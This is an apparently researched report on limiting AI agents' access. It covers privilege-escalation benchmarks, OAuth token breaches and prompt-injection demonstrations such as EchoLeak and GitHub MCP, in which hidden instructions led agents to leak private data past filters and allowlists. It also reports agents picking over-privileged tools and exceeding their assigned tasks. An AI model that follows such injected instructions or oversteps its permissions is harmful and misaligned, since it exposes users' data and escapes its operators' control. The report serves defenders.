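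Li and colleagues argue that larger models aren't consistently better at avoiding excess access. In the tool test, GPT-5.4 chose over-privileged tools less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (43.8% against 58.8%). Its total failure rate was higher (66.6% against 59.3%) because the total also counts empty and unreadable answers, which made up 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's failures. In the skill test, GPT-5.4 chose excess access more often than the smaller model, so the evidence on size is mixed.

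FORTIS tested newer models than ToolPrivBench, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but developers have since released stronger ones. The newest models in the October rerun were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these experiments measured how often the latest models choose more access than a task needs.

### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

Agents might choose better if tool descriptions showed how powerful each tool is. In their rerun of ToolPrivBench, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool's description giving its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They tested eight models under five conditions: no addition, the labels, an instruction to follow least privilege, the labels and instruction together, and a neutral label that gave only the tool's typical response time. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, where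 they reduced early escalation by 19.3 percentage points.

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Escalated early | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Neutral labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

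The neutral labels produced no meaningful reduction on any of the eight models, and they significantly increased early escalation on two. The benefit therefore came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. In a smaller test on two models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when the researchers replaced 30% of their values with random numbers.

On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed escalation. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three limited tools, got three errors and then switched to the same high-privilege tool. When it also had the instruction, which advises retrying at the same level of privilege, it called the first tool again and succeeded. The combination slightly lowered this model's overall completion rate,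 from 96.0% to 90.4%.

Labels complement enforcement because they influence which of its permitted tools an agent chooses. The retailer may need to let its agent use the database tool for bulk corrections. An access check will then allow that tool on every ticket, including one about a misspelt street name. A label could lead the agent to use the address tool for that ticket instead.

But the agent can ignore a label, just as the models in FORTIS exceeded the limits in their guides. Even with both labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessary high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. An attacker who can edit a tool's description could also give a dangerous tool a label that understates its danger. If a mistaken database update would be serious enough, the retailer has to withhold the update tool from the agent on tickets that don't require it, which means working out beforehand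 which tools each kind of ticket needs.

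## Breaches that moved through connected systems

Attackers have used the connections between business systems to get from one company into many others. In three breaches, they stole tokens that people had granted to a chatbot (Salesloft Drift, 2025), an AI office tool (Vercel, 2026) and a supplier of connectors (Composio, 2026). All three exposed companies' data or credentials. In two other cases from 2025, EchoLeak and GitHub MCP, researchers showed that untrusted content could lead an agent to disclose private data.

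Most of the stolen tokens were OAuth tokens. OAuth is a common way to let one application use a person's account in another without sharing a password. The user agrees once, and the application keeps a token that it can use from then on. A company that supplies a chatbot to hundreds of customers therefore stores tokens for all of them, and a thief who breaks into the supplier may get every token.

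### The tokens behind the Drift chatbot

Drift is a chatbot from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The first system the attacker is known to have accessed was Salesloft's GitHub account. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to it from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

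In August the attacker used these tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the attacker mainly wanted to collect more credentials, because it searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At each company, it could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift.

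Drift stored the tokens because its chatbot used them, and Salesforce accepted each one because a customer had approved the connection. The attackers therefore did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce after gaining initial access.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published a detailed account of its losses. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, studied how the system was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 keys to its own services, which customers sometimes paste into tickets when they need help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. But any key left in a ticket could have started another chain of breaches, like the warehouse key pasted into the retailer's setup guide.

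CyberScoop quoted Larsen as saying that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says instead that the attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organisations. Larsen's wording is safer, because a stolen token can expose a company even if the thief never uses it successfully.

The attacker also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce system of Okta, which sells identity software. The attempt failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). At Cloudflare, the attacker had logged in from rented cloud servers. Blocking unfamiliar addresses is therefore the single measure with the best evidence that it would have stopped the thefts from Salesforce, because the same attacker failed with the same kind of token against a company that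 used it.

The restriction took considerable work because Okta had to route its employees' traffic through a private network with known addresses. Okta can't apply the restriction everywhere because many software suppliers don't support it. It would have failed if the attacker had sent the requests from Drift's own servers.

Companies without a narrower control had to cut connections entirely. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, although investigators found no evidence of more than limited reconnaissance there. Salesloft's users could no longer import Salesforce records, and its sales forecasts became stale or unavailable. Some of its AI agents kept running, but only on customer data received before the disconnection.

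### An employee's AI tool and the Vercel breach

The breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, began with a connection that one employee had made to an AI office suite. The suite, from a small company called Context.ai, let agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

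Trend Micro, a security company, traces the first foothold to malware at Context.ai. Vercel (2026) describes the later steps in its own report.

| System reached | What made the step possible |
|---|---|
| Context.ai's systems | Password-stealing malware, in about February 2026 |
| The employee's Google Workspace account | The OAuth token the employee had granted to Context.ai |
| The employee's Vercel account | Control of the employee's Workspace account |
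| An internal Vercel environment | Access gained through the employee's Vercel account |
| Customers' environment variables | Vercel's systems could decrypt any variable not marked "sensitive" |

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. Customers who hadn't done so had to replace any secrets the attacker might have read. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

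Vercel hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data. It first identified a "limited subset" and later added a small number of accounts. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, but the asking price is poor evidence of how much was taken.

The employee's broad grant would have been the most useful link to remove. Context.ai says that Vercel's Google Workspace settings allowed it, though each company has an interest in emphasizing the other's role in the breach. The attacker needed both the weakness at Context.ai and the one in Vercel's settings, but Vercel controlled only its settings. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve such a grant, the administrator could have refused it or reduced its scope, although employees would then have to wait for approval before trying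 a new tool. A review of Vercel's official suppliers would probably have missed the connection, because Context.ai wasn't one of them.

### Composio's monitoring tool

Composio supplies connectors to companies that build agents, and it stores the tokens their users grant. An attacker broke into its systems in May 2026. Composio (2026) reports that the attacker first got in through an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's infrastructure and reported connector failures. The attacker used this tool to gain elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tools and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio executes tool calls.

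Composio's breach involved both token theft and the misuse of an agent's access. The company hasn't explained whether the attacker steered the model with text or exploited the software around it, so the breach isn't clear evidence of prompt injection.

The leak included 5,001 connections to GitHub and about 40 to other services, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it held roughly 1.7 million. One of the leaked GitHub tokens gave access to Composio's own production code. The attacker probably also had access to a store of 5,241 keys that customers use to call Composio's service. Composio hasn't said what data the attacker read with these credentials.

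Some of the people affected by the theft from Composio weren't its direct customers. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident*, Hyperagent used Composio to connect its product to outside services, and the breach affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers.

The best link to remove was probably the path from the monitoring tool to the repair systems. A tool that reports failures needs to read error messages and send alerts, but not to change connectors. Without this path, a person would have to start repairs that Composio had automated. The case for this limit is weaker than for Okta's, because nobody has tested it against the same attacker. Composio says the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, so another route might have worked.

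Composio's emergency measures also disrupted legitimate work. It deleted every customer key created before a cutoff on 22 May, which stopped customers' applications until they installed new keys. It also restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. Composio could then refuse a valid request from a customer whose address had changed or who had switched to a VPN. Refusing an action that approved work needs is called a false denial. Okta had avoided much of this problem by giving its employees' traffic known addresses before it enforced address restrictions.

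Composio warned that a token might still work at the connected service after a customer deleted the connection in Composio, and that it couldn't revoke some connections itself, though these were fewer than 5%. A company that removes a connector from an agent's list may therefore also need to cancel the token at the service that issued it.

### Agents steered by untrusted content

An attacker has to break into a system to steal the tokens it stores, but may only need to send an email to exploit an agent that reads outside content. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chats.

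Researchers sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It followed the instructions and placed sensitive information in its answer in a way that made the employee's application send it to an outside server, without the employee having to click anything.

Each connection had a legitimate purpose. The mailbox accepted messages from strangers, as a business mailbox normally must. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. The application could load content only from an allowlist of permitted destinations, but a Microsoft service on that list relayed the request to the outside server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack also got past one filter for hostile instructions and another for external links.

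Removing the relay from the allowlist would have stopped the version of the attack that needed no click, but Ravia's team had other versions. One required the employee to click a link, and another required the employee to accept an invitation and used a different Microsoft service. Keeping outside email out of any context that contained internal documents would have stopped them all.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict separation of this kind, although they acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. For example, an employee preparing for a negotiation may need a summary that draws on both the supplier's emails and the company's internal notes. They also suggest labelling outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions in it. This would keep Copilot more useful, but the model might still follow a hostile instruction.

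Ravia believes no setting a customer's administrator could change would have prevented the attack. The researchers reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

The second demonstration needed only one connector. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected an agent running Claude Opus 4 to a test GitHub account with public and private code repositories. They posted an issue containing hostile instructions on a public repository, which anyone can do, and then asked the agent to look at that repository's open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published some of their contents, including the test user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed change to the public one.

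This one connector had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: untrusted content in the public issues, sensitive data in the private repositories, and a way to send that data out through a public proposal. The agent was allowed to use both kinds of repository, so GitHub's access controls wouldn't block any single step. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem through changes to its server alone. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose to allow every call and stop checking.

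Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own security product can enforce. This would have stopped the leak, because the agent had already opened the public repository when it tried to read the private ones. The company says agents would keep their full functionality within the permitted boundary, but some ordinary work requires more than one repository. For example, a developer may want an agent to change a shared library in one repository and then update the program that uses it in another. The request in the demonstration required access only to the public repository.

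Both demonstrations used models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would follow such instructions.

### Agents that exceed their task and breaches that go unreported

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exceeded their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents can also do this in everyday use, as when the agent at Meta posted advice that nobody had approved. Such cases are easy to miss because, without an attacker, investigators have no stolen token or hostile email to look for. The agent uses its own valid permissions, and its calls may look much like approved work in a log.

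Even thefts can stay hidden from the companies they affect. Cloudflare learned of its loss only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it, six days after the attacker copied the support cases. Context.ai stopped an intrusion in March 2026 but didn't realise until April, with Vercel's help, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. When Vercel searched its logs more widely, it found other compromised customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the breach.

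Even professional investigators may not find out how an attacker first got in. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* describes a June 2026 breach that involved a stolen GitHub token and a service for connecting business systems. The investigators didn't establish how the attacker got the token.

Published cases are also a selected sample, because researchers tend to publish attacks that worked, usually on well-known products, and several of the accounts here come from companies that sell a defence. Counting published reports can't correct for this. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which no outsider lost anything. The five cases therefore can't show how often agents or their connections cause breaches, or which kind is most common.

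They also don't show how serious prompt injection is in practice. Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak most people considered such attacks theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Both accounts can be true if researchers had demonstrated many attacks but nobody had confirmed a breach.

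All the known losses in these five cases came from breaches that involved stolen tokens. This may partly reflect what investigators can detect, since a thief's login from an unfamiliar address stands out more than an agent's request from its usual one. Attackers have also done real harm by manipulating an agent, as when they took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. But a company has good reason to start with its stored tokens, because Okta's experience shows that limiting where a token works can stop a real attack.

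## Finding dangerous combinations of access

A company that reviews one permission at a time will miss many dangerous combinations. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 13,598 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed. The marketplace hosting the skills had checked each one and labelled it clean, but the researchers found 612 chains in which one skill's output could lead the agent to misuse another. In 84 of these chains (13.7%), a separate commercial scanner had also rated every skill safe.

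Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s.

### Whether someone can ever obtain a right

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a matrix. Each user or program has a row, each file or other object has a column, and the cell where they meet lists that user's or program's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and others might create new users and files.

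The safety question is whether any sequence of these commands could give a particular right to someone who shouldn't have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a general-purpose computer. The cells store the computer's data, the commands carry out its steps, and the dangerous right appears only if the computer halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

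This rules out a universal checker, but a checker for a particular kind of system may still be possible. The 1976 paper gives an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though it acknowledges that such systems aren't very realistic. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to its size. In their take-grant model, permissions form a graph that can change in only four ways: a user or program can take another's rights, grant its own rights, create something new, or remove rights.

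If a colleague has pasted a warehouse key into the setup guide, the retailer's support agent can "take" whatever access the key provides. An agent that manages staff groups can "grant" access to other people. Powers like these make future access hard to predict. If the retailer's agents can't obtain new credentials, create other agents or edit groups, their permissions stay fixed while they work, and a simple graph search can find everything they might reach. The retailer then needs someone else to do that administrative work.

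An agent can leak data without gaining any new rights, as when a hostile ticket gets the support agent to send out another customer's address. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two graphs. One tracks the authority that users delegate to agents, which shows whether the agent may send a reply. The other tracks where content came from and where it can go, which shows whether the text that prompted the reply should have been able to cause it.

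### Drawing the support agent's access graph

In an access graph, the nodes are systems, agents and outside parties, and the edges are reads, writes, sends and delegations. Each edge points in the direction that information or influence moves, so a read points from the system to the agent. The support agent's main edges include one to the finance department's refund automation, which pays out when a ticket has the right label.

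| Edge | Kind | What moves along it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders → ticket inbox | Send | Messages and attachments |
| Ticket inbox → support agent | Read | Untrusted text |
| Customer records → support agent | Read | Addresses and payment history |
| Support agent → outsiders | Send | Replies to tickets |
| Support agent → ticket labels | Write | Labels such as "refund approved" |
| Ticket labels → refund automation | Read | The label |
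| Refund automation → payment system | Write | A refund |
| Support agent → billing agent | Delegate | A request to explain a charge |

To search the graph, the retailer starts at the outsiders, follows every edge, and marks each node it reaches. It then repeats this from the newly marked nodes until it finds no new ones. The search reaches the support agent in two steps and the payment system in five. A stranger's message can therefore influence a refund, although nobody gave the support agent access to payments.

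To find possible data theft, the retailer also traces where its private data can go. Customer records can reach the support agent, which can send them to outsiders. The same agent receives text from strangers, so a stranger may be able to make it disclose the records.

The graph is useful only if its edges are realistic. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a system that attacks agents in tests and records what each tool needs before it can run. For example, a tool that creates a document can supply what a sharing tool needs, but a tool that reads a document doesn't supply the permission to change who can see it. Even a correct edge shows only that one tool can help another run, because the second tool may have other requirements.

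Software can also build the graph while agents work. The framework in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* adds a node for every tool call. Suppose a text message tells an agent that reads messages to have a settings agent uninstall an app. When the first agent passes on the request, the framework adds an edge between the two agents. This graph contains no speculative edges, but it can't show the company a path that no agent has used yet.

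### How many of the paths work

Many paths on a simple graph don't work in practice. Li and colleagues' program, KnotScryer, adds an edge between two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and control the second's input. The data types must also match, and the skills' own files must provide evidence for the connection. The program then searches for paths that send out private data, let untrusted content control a task, run code, or write manipulative content into lasting memory or settings. Finally, a language model checks whether a plausible task would link the steps.

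The researchers tested each chain by planting hostile content where the first skill would read it, giving the agent a generic task, and checking whether the agent then misused the last skill. With the model GLM-5.1, KnotScryer's chains worked in 85.6% of tests across three agent frameworks. The researchers also tested 500 candidates sampled from a simpler graph that connected skills whenever their data types matched. Only 18.2% of those tests succeeded, so a path on a simple graph justifies investigation but doesn't prove a vulnerability.

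KnotScryer's chains also worked in 75.1% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 77.0% with GPT-5.5, though developers have since released stronger models. A chain counted as working if either of two attempts succeeded.

In a case much like the support agent's, an agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked it to check the mail and handle whatever was needed, and a phishing message got it to send confidential contract amounts to the attacker. The attacker had an advantage because the message named the sending skill, which a real outsider might not know.

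KnotScryer's strict conditions also exclude chains that work. Under those conditions, the tool found 13 chains among 1,062 popular skills. When the researchers dropped the condition that the agent must see the first skill's output, they got 126 candidates, and 40.0% of the tests on them succeeded, so at least 50 of the candidates must have worked in some framework. A company could use the strict list to decide what to fix first, but it shouldn't assume that every other combination is safe.

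### Scoring combinations by distance

A large company may have more paths than it can investigate, so *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes scoring combinations by how far apart the connected resources are in the organisation. The company maps its structure as a tree, with the whole company at the root, then departments, teams and individual resources. For two different resources, D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and the distance between them is 2^-(2D+1).

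| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance | With a multiplier of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| One department | 1 | 0.125 | 0.21875 |
| One team | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0546875 |

Each extra level divides the distance by four. The company then multiplies this by a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2, using the higher value of the two resources. The multiplier depends on whether a resource involves approvals or direct access, and whether its confidentiality or integrity matters. Because it never exceeds 2, sensitivity can't outweigh a level of the hierarchy. The most sensitive pair within one department scores 0.25, less than the 0.5 for an ordinary pair in different departments.

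Parisel uses these scores to draw an influence graph. The graph has an arrow from agent A to agent B if the pair's score reaches a threshold and either the two can communicate directly or A can write to something that B can read. For agents that share a resource, the score is the largest distance between anything A can write and anything B can read.

Suppose the retailer treats the refund automation as an agent. The support agent writes ticket labels in customer service, and the automation reads those labels and payment accounts in finance. The labels and accounts have only the company root in common, so with a multiplier of 1.75 the score is 0.875. That is well above the threshold of 0.21875 in Parisel's example, so the graph includes an arrow from the support agent to the automation.

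An agent's effective autonomy then consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence. A system satisfies "least autonomy" if it meets three requirements:

- No two permissions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set budget, which is 0.5 in Parisel's example. The support agent would fail at 0.875.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No agents can combine their roles to defeat an approval or cross a boundary that the company wants to maintain. For instance, an agent that requests refunds shouldn't write the evidence that another agent uses to approve them.

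The threshold is a policy choice, and small changes can matter. In Parisel's example, two agents in one department have a score of 0.21875, which is just enough for an arrow, but they would lose it if the company raised the threshold to 0.22. Parisel advises companies to record why they chose a value. Parisel uses an invented company and doesn't test whether high scores predict real harm.

The scoring also has gaps that matter for the support agent. For a shared resource, the score leaves out what the second agent can write. If the refund automation can issue payments but can't read payment accounts, the arrow may disappear even though the refunds still go out. Distance is also a poor guide to data theft within one department. If the customer records and the reply tool both belong to customer service, the pair scores at most 0.25 and stays within the budget, yet the agent can still send one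 customer's address to another. Parisel acknowledges a related limit, that the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero because both actions involve the same resource. The retailer would still need the path search to find these dangers.

### Testing capabilities together

Parisel calls the weighted distance a "compositional blast radius", but security teams more often use "blast radius" for the harm that a failure could cause. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses "reachable surface" for everything an agent could read, change or contact, including the outside addresses it could send data to. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that a company's controls would still allow. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before a person or another system must make an independent decision.

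OpenAI applies these terms to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval for each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent still reads sensitive records and might disclose them another way. The retailer's support agent, for example, could put an address into a web request, so approving its replies would reduce its blast radius less than the retailer might expect.

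The guide advises companies to review each capability both alone and in combination, and to make testing combinations central to their security testing. Its examples of dangerous pairs are access to sensitive data with a way to send it outside the company, and a command shell with unrestricted network access. It also recommends a new review whenever a connector changes, because an update can add a write action to a read-only connector. These recommendations are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't measure how much they reduce harm.

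To test a path from its access graph, the retailer could copy the support system and fill the copy with fake customer records. It would plant a harmless version of a hostile instruction in a ticket, ask the agent to handle the ticket as usual, and check whether any fake data arrived at a test address. It would check the address because another control may block the agent's attempt to disclose the data.

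*ChainFuzzer* (2026) automates this kind of testing. In its main example, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let text from the web run as code. ChainFuzzer records the tool calls and the evidence of their effect so developers can check the result.

Models don't always respond the same way, so the retailer should repeat each test. At ten runs each, the 60 three-step chains in the earlier example would need 600 runs, and a new connector with one tool of each kind would raise this to 1,200. The retailer could start with the chains that would do the most damage. It should also run ordinary tickets through the same system, since a fix that stops the hostile ticket may block legitimate replies.

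### Detecting suspicious sequences of calls

Tests can't cover every chain, so some researchers try to recognise an attack from the agent's calls. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) presents a design for a program that sits between an MCP client and its servers and observes every call and response. The program converts each call into 20 numbers covering the type of tool, the sensitivity of the arguments, the movement of data, the timing and any signs of hostile text in the response.

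A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, then assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. Five rules check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. The designers chose ten because documented attacks took four to seven calls.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Exploring tools, then immediately accessing sensitive data | Warn a person |
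| Moving sensitive data across two or more servers | Warn a person |
| Reading sensitive data, then sending it out within five calls | Block the call |
| Jumping two or more stages at once | Warn a person |
| Changing a configuration late in the sequence | Block the call |

ChainWatch is a specification, not a working system. Narayan and colleagues traced five attacks from the research literature through the design using illustrative values, so they report no detection rate. They expect that the multiple-server rule could flag legitimate work. The data-sending rule could flag even more of the support agent's legitimate work, because the agent reads a customer's record and then replies on almost every ticket. Whether the rule blocked those replies would depend on how the model classified the lookup. The rule could also miss an attack spread over more calls.

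Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained several attack detectors on recorded sessions and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.64 when it used information such as tool names and response lengths, and 0.917 when it used the content of the arguments and responses. Most of the attacks changed what the calls contained rather than which tools the agent used. The hostile ticket would be an attack of this kind.

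Such attacks can be hard to catch even with access to the content. Zavrak's detector caught 36.8% of attacks that changed only a call's arguments. It also judges a session only after it ends, so it could help with an investigation but couldn't stop a reply. Zavrak found that using the same tasks in training and test data can greatly inflate a detector's results, and in one case this raised a score by almost 26 percentage points. A company should ask vendors about this overlap before trusting their figures.

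*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that runs during a session. Every ten seconds, it draws a graph of agents, servers, tools and destinations, without reading the content of the calls. In a simulated smart home, it caught 55.7% of attack sessions with its false-alarm rate limited to 2%. A model that used the order of calls but not the graph caught 22.8%. The attacks involved unfamiliar destinations or newly installed servers, which are easier to detect than an improper reply to a customer.

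False alarms would be a serious problem at a busy support desk. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 tickets a day, of which 10 are hostile, and each detector performs as well as it did in its study.

| Detector | Hostile tickets caught, on average | Harmless tickets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, graph network | 7.7 | 1,069 |
| Zavrak, highest-scoring detector | 9.3 | 709 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 5.6 | 200 |

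Even with the fewest false alarms, about 97% of the alerts would be for harmless tickets. The retailer might use the alerts to choose which sessions a person should review, but blocking every flagged ticket would stop about 200 harmless ones a day.

### Connections missing from the graph

A graph can't show a path through a connection that nobody has recorded. The retailer will find the refund path only if the person drawing the graph knows about the finance department's automation. An employee may also have connected a tool without telling anyone, as happened at Vercel. Monitoring can miss activity too. *AGATE* notes that the software around an agent can inspect a proposed tool call but can't see effects caused by other programs or remote services. Zhan and colleagues likewise exclude actions that bypass MCP.

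OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of every agent that lists its owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The retailer could compare this inventory with its network logs and the tokens its services have issued, then add any missing connections. It should also ask each department which automations act on text or labels that an agent can write. The refund automation might use an old token that nobody associates with AI, so a search limited to agents' own credentials would miss it.

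## Limiting which systems an agent can connect to

Once the retailer finds a dangerous path in its access graph, it can block a connection on that path. It can do this on the network, in the sandbox where an agent runs commands, at a gateway that handles tool calls, or in the platform where employees build agents. Controls in these places differ in how much of a request they can inspect and how many of the agent's routes they cover.

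| Where the company refuses the connection | What the check can inspect | What it decides on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | Addresses and ports | Whether one machine may contact another | Encrypted contents, the task, the account at the other end |
| Sandbox with a proxy | The server name that a command requests | Whether that name is on an allowlist | Encrypted contents by default, and any tool outside the sandbox |
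| Gateway | The tool, its arguments and its response | Whether this agent may do this to this resource | Calls that take another route, and meaning hidden in free text |
| Connector policy | The connectors an agent uses | Whether the agent may use them, alone or together | The data that passes and the account behind each connector |

### Network segments and outbound allowlists

Segmentation divides a company's network into zones and limits the traffic between them. The retailer could put the server that runs its support agent in a zone that can contact the ticket system and the customer database but not payroll. An outbound allowlist specifies which destinations outside the company the agent can contact, and the firewall blocks all others. The network enforces both rules without involving the model, so nothing a stranger writes in a ticket can change them.

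Most companies already have the equipment to limit which systems an agent can connect to. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix describes letting agents communicate only on specific ports with a specific target. Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner suggests using ordinary segmentation and firewall rules to build an isolated environment for testing agents, then checking it for open ports and other ways out.

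Limits inside the network matter as much as limits at its edge. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a test of a customer chatbot that could summarise its own application's log. Mandiant's testers got hostile text into the log. When the chatbot summarised the log, a browser on the server loaded the text, and the testers gained access to other cloud resources that the application used. Tighter segmentation could have reduced how many resources that server could reach, though the application would still have needed some of them.

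Like the customer database, a firewall can't identify which lookups a hostile ticket prompted. It also covers only traffic that crosses the retailer's own network. If one supplier hosts the support agent and another hosts the ticket system, their servers connect directly to each other, bypassing the retailer's firewall. The retailer then depends on the controls that the suppliers offer.

### Sandboxes that send traffic through a proxy

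Coding agents run shell commands, which can start almost any program and contact almost any server. A sandbox restricts what those commands can access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands cannot reach the network directly. Their traffic has to pass through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks the requested server's name against lists of allowed and denied domains.

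Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, but an administrator can have it refuse instead. In one mode, the agent names the servers a command needs and a second model reviews the request. An approval covers only that command, so it doesn't add to a permanent list that slowly grows.

A firm boundary can also save work, since users don't have to approve each command inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts may also improve safety, because people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. But the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many legitimate commands it broke.

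The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, its tool for fetching web pages and any MCP servers on the same machine run outside it. A developer could allow sandboxed commands to contact a single domain and still have an email connector that can send messages to anyone. The retailer's support agent works almost entirely through connectors, so this sandbox would hardly restrict it. The retailer would have to put the whole agent process in a container or virtual machine with its own network rules.

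Some default settings also let work continue outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, depending on the user's settings. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

The sandbox breaks some common tools. Docker, which developers use to package and run software, doesn't work inside it. Most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted server, because they don't use the proxy. The usual fix is to exclude the affected command from the sandbox, but the command then runs with the user's full access to files and the network. So a developer who wanted to reach one database may end up removing every limit on the script that queries it. If that script is in the project folder, the agent can also rewrite it. Anthropic advises allowing one more folder or server instead when that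 is enough, but this doesn't help a tool that can't use the proxy.

### Gateways and registries of approved tools

A registry lists the tools and MCP servers that a company has approved, and a gateway blocks calls to anything else. A registry does little without a gateway. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiding a tool from an agent isn't enough if the agent can still call it.

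Approval can also go out of date when a tool changes. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list substituted tools and manipulated versions among the risks of open registries, which they found to be among the less protected parts of the Model Context Protocol. A company can limit its approval to a particular version, but it may then wait longer for bug fixes.

A gateway can inspect much more than a firewall can. Millstone and colleagues propose a design that translates each tool call into an operation, a resource, and the records and fields involved. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and a second policy for a particular agent can only narrow those limits. The platform, not the agent, supplies the agent's identity, so the agent can't choose a more permissive policy.

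The gateway can deny a call, hold it for an outside decision or narrow its query before the call runs. It can also remove records and fields from the response before the model receives them. When the retailer's agent looks up a late parcel, for example, the gateway could return the order and leave out the payment history.

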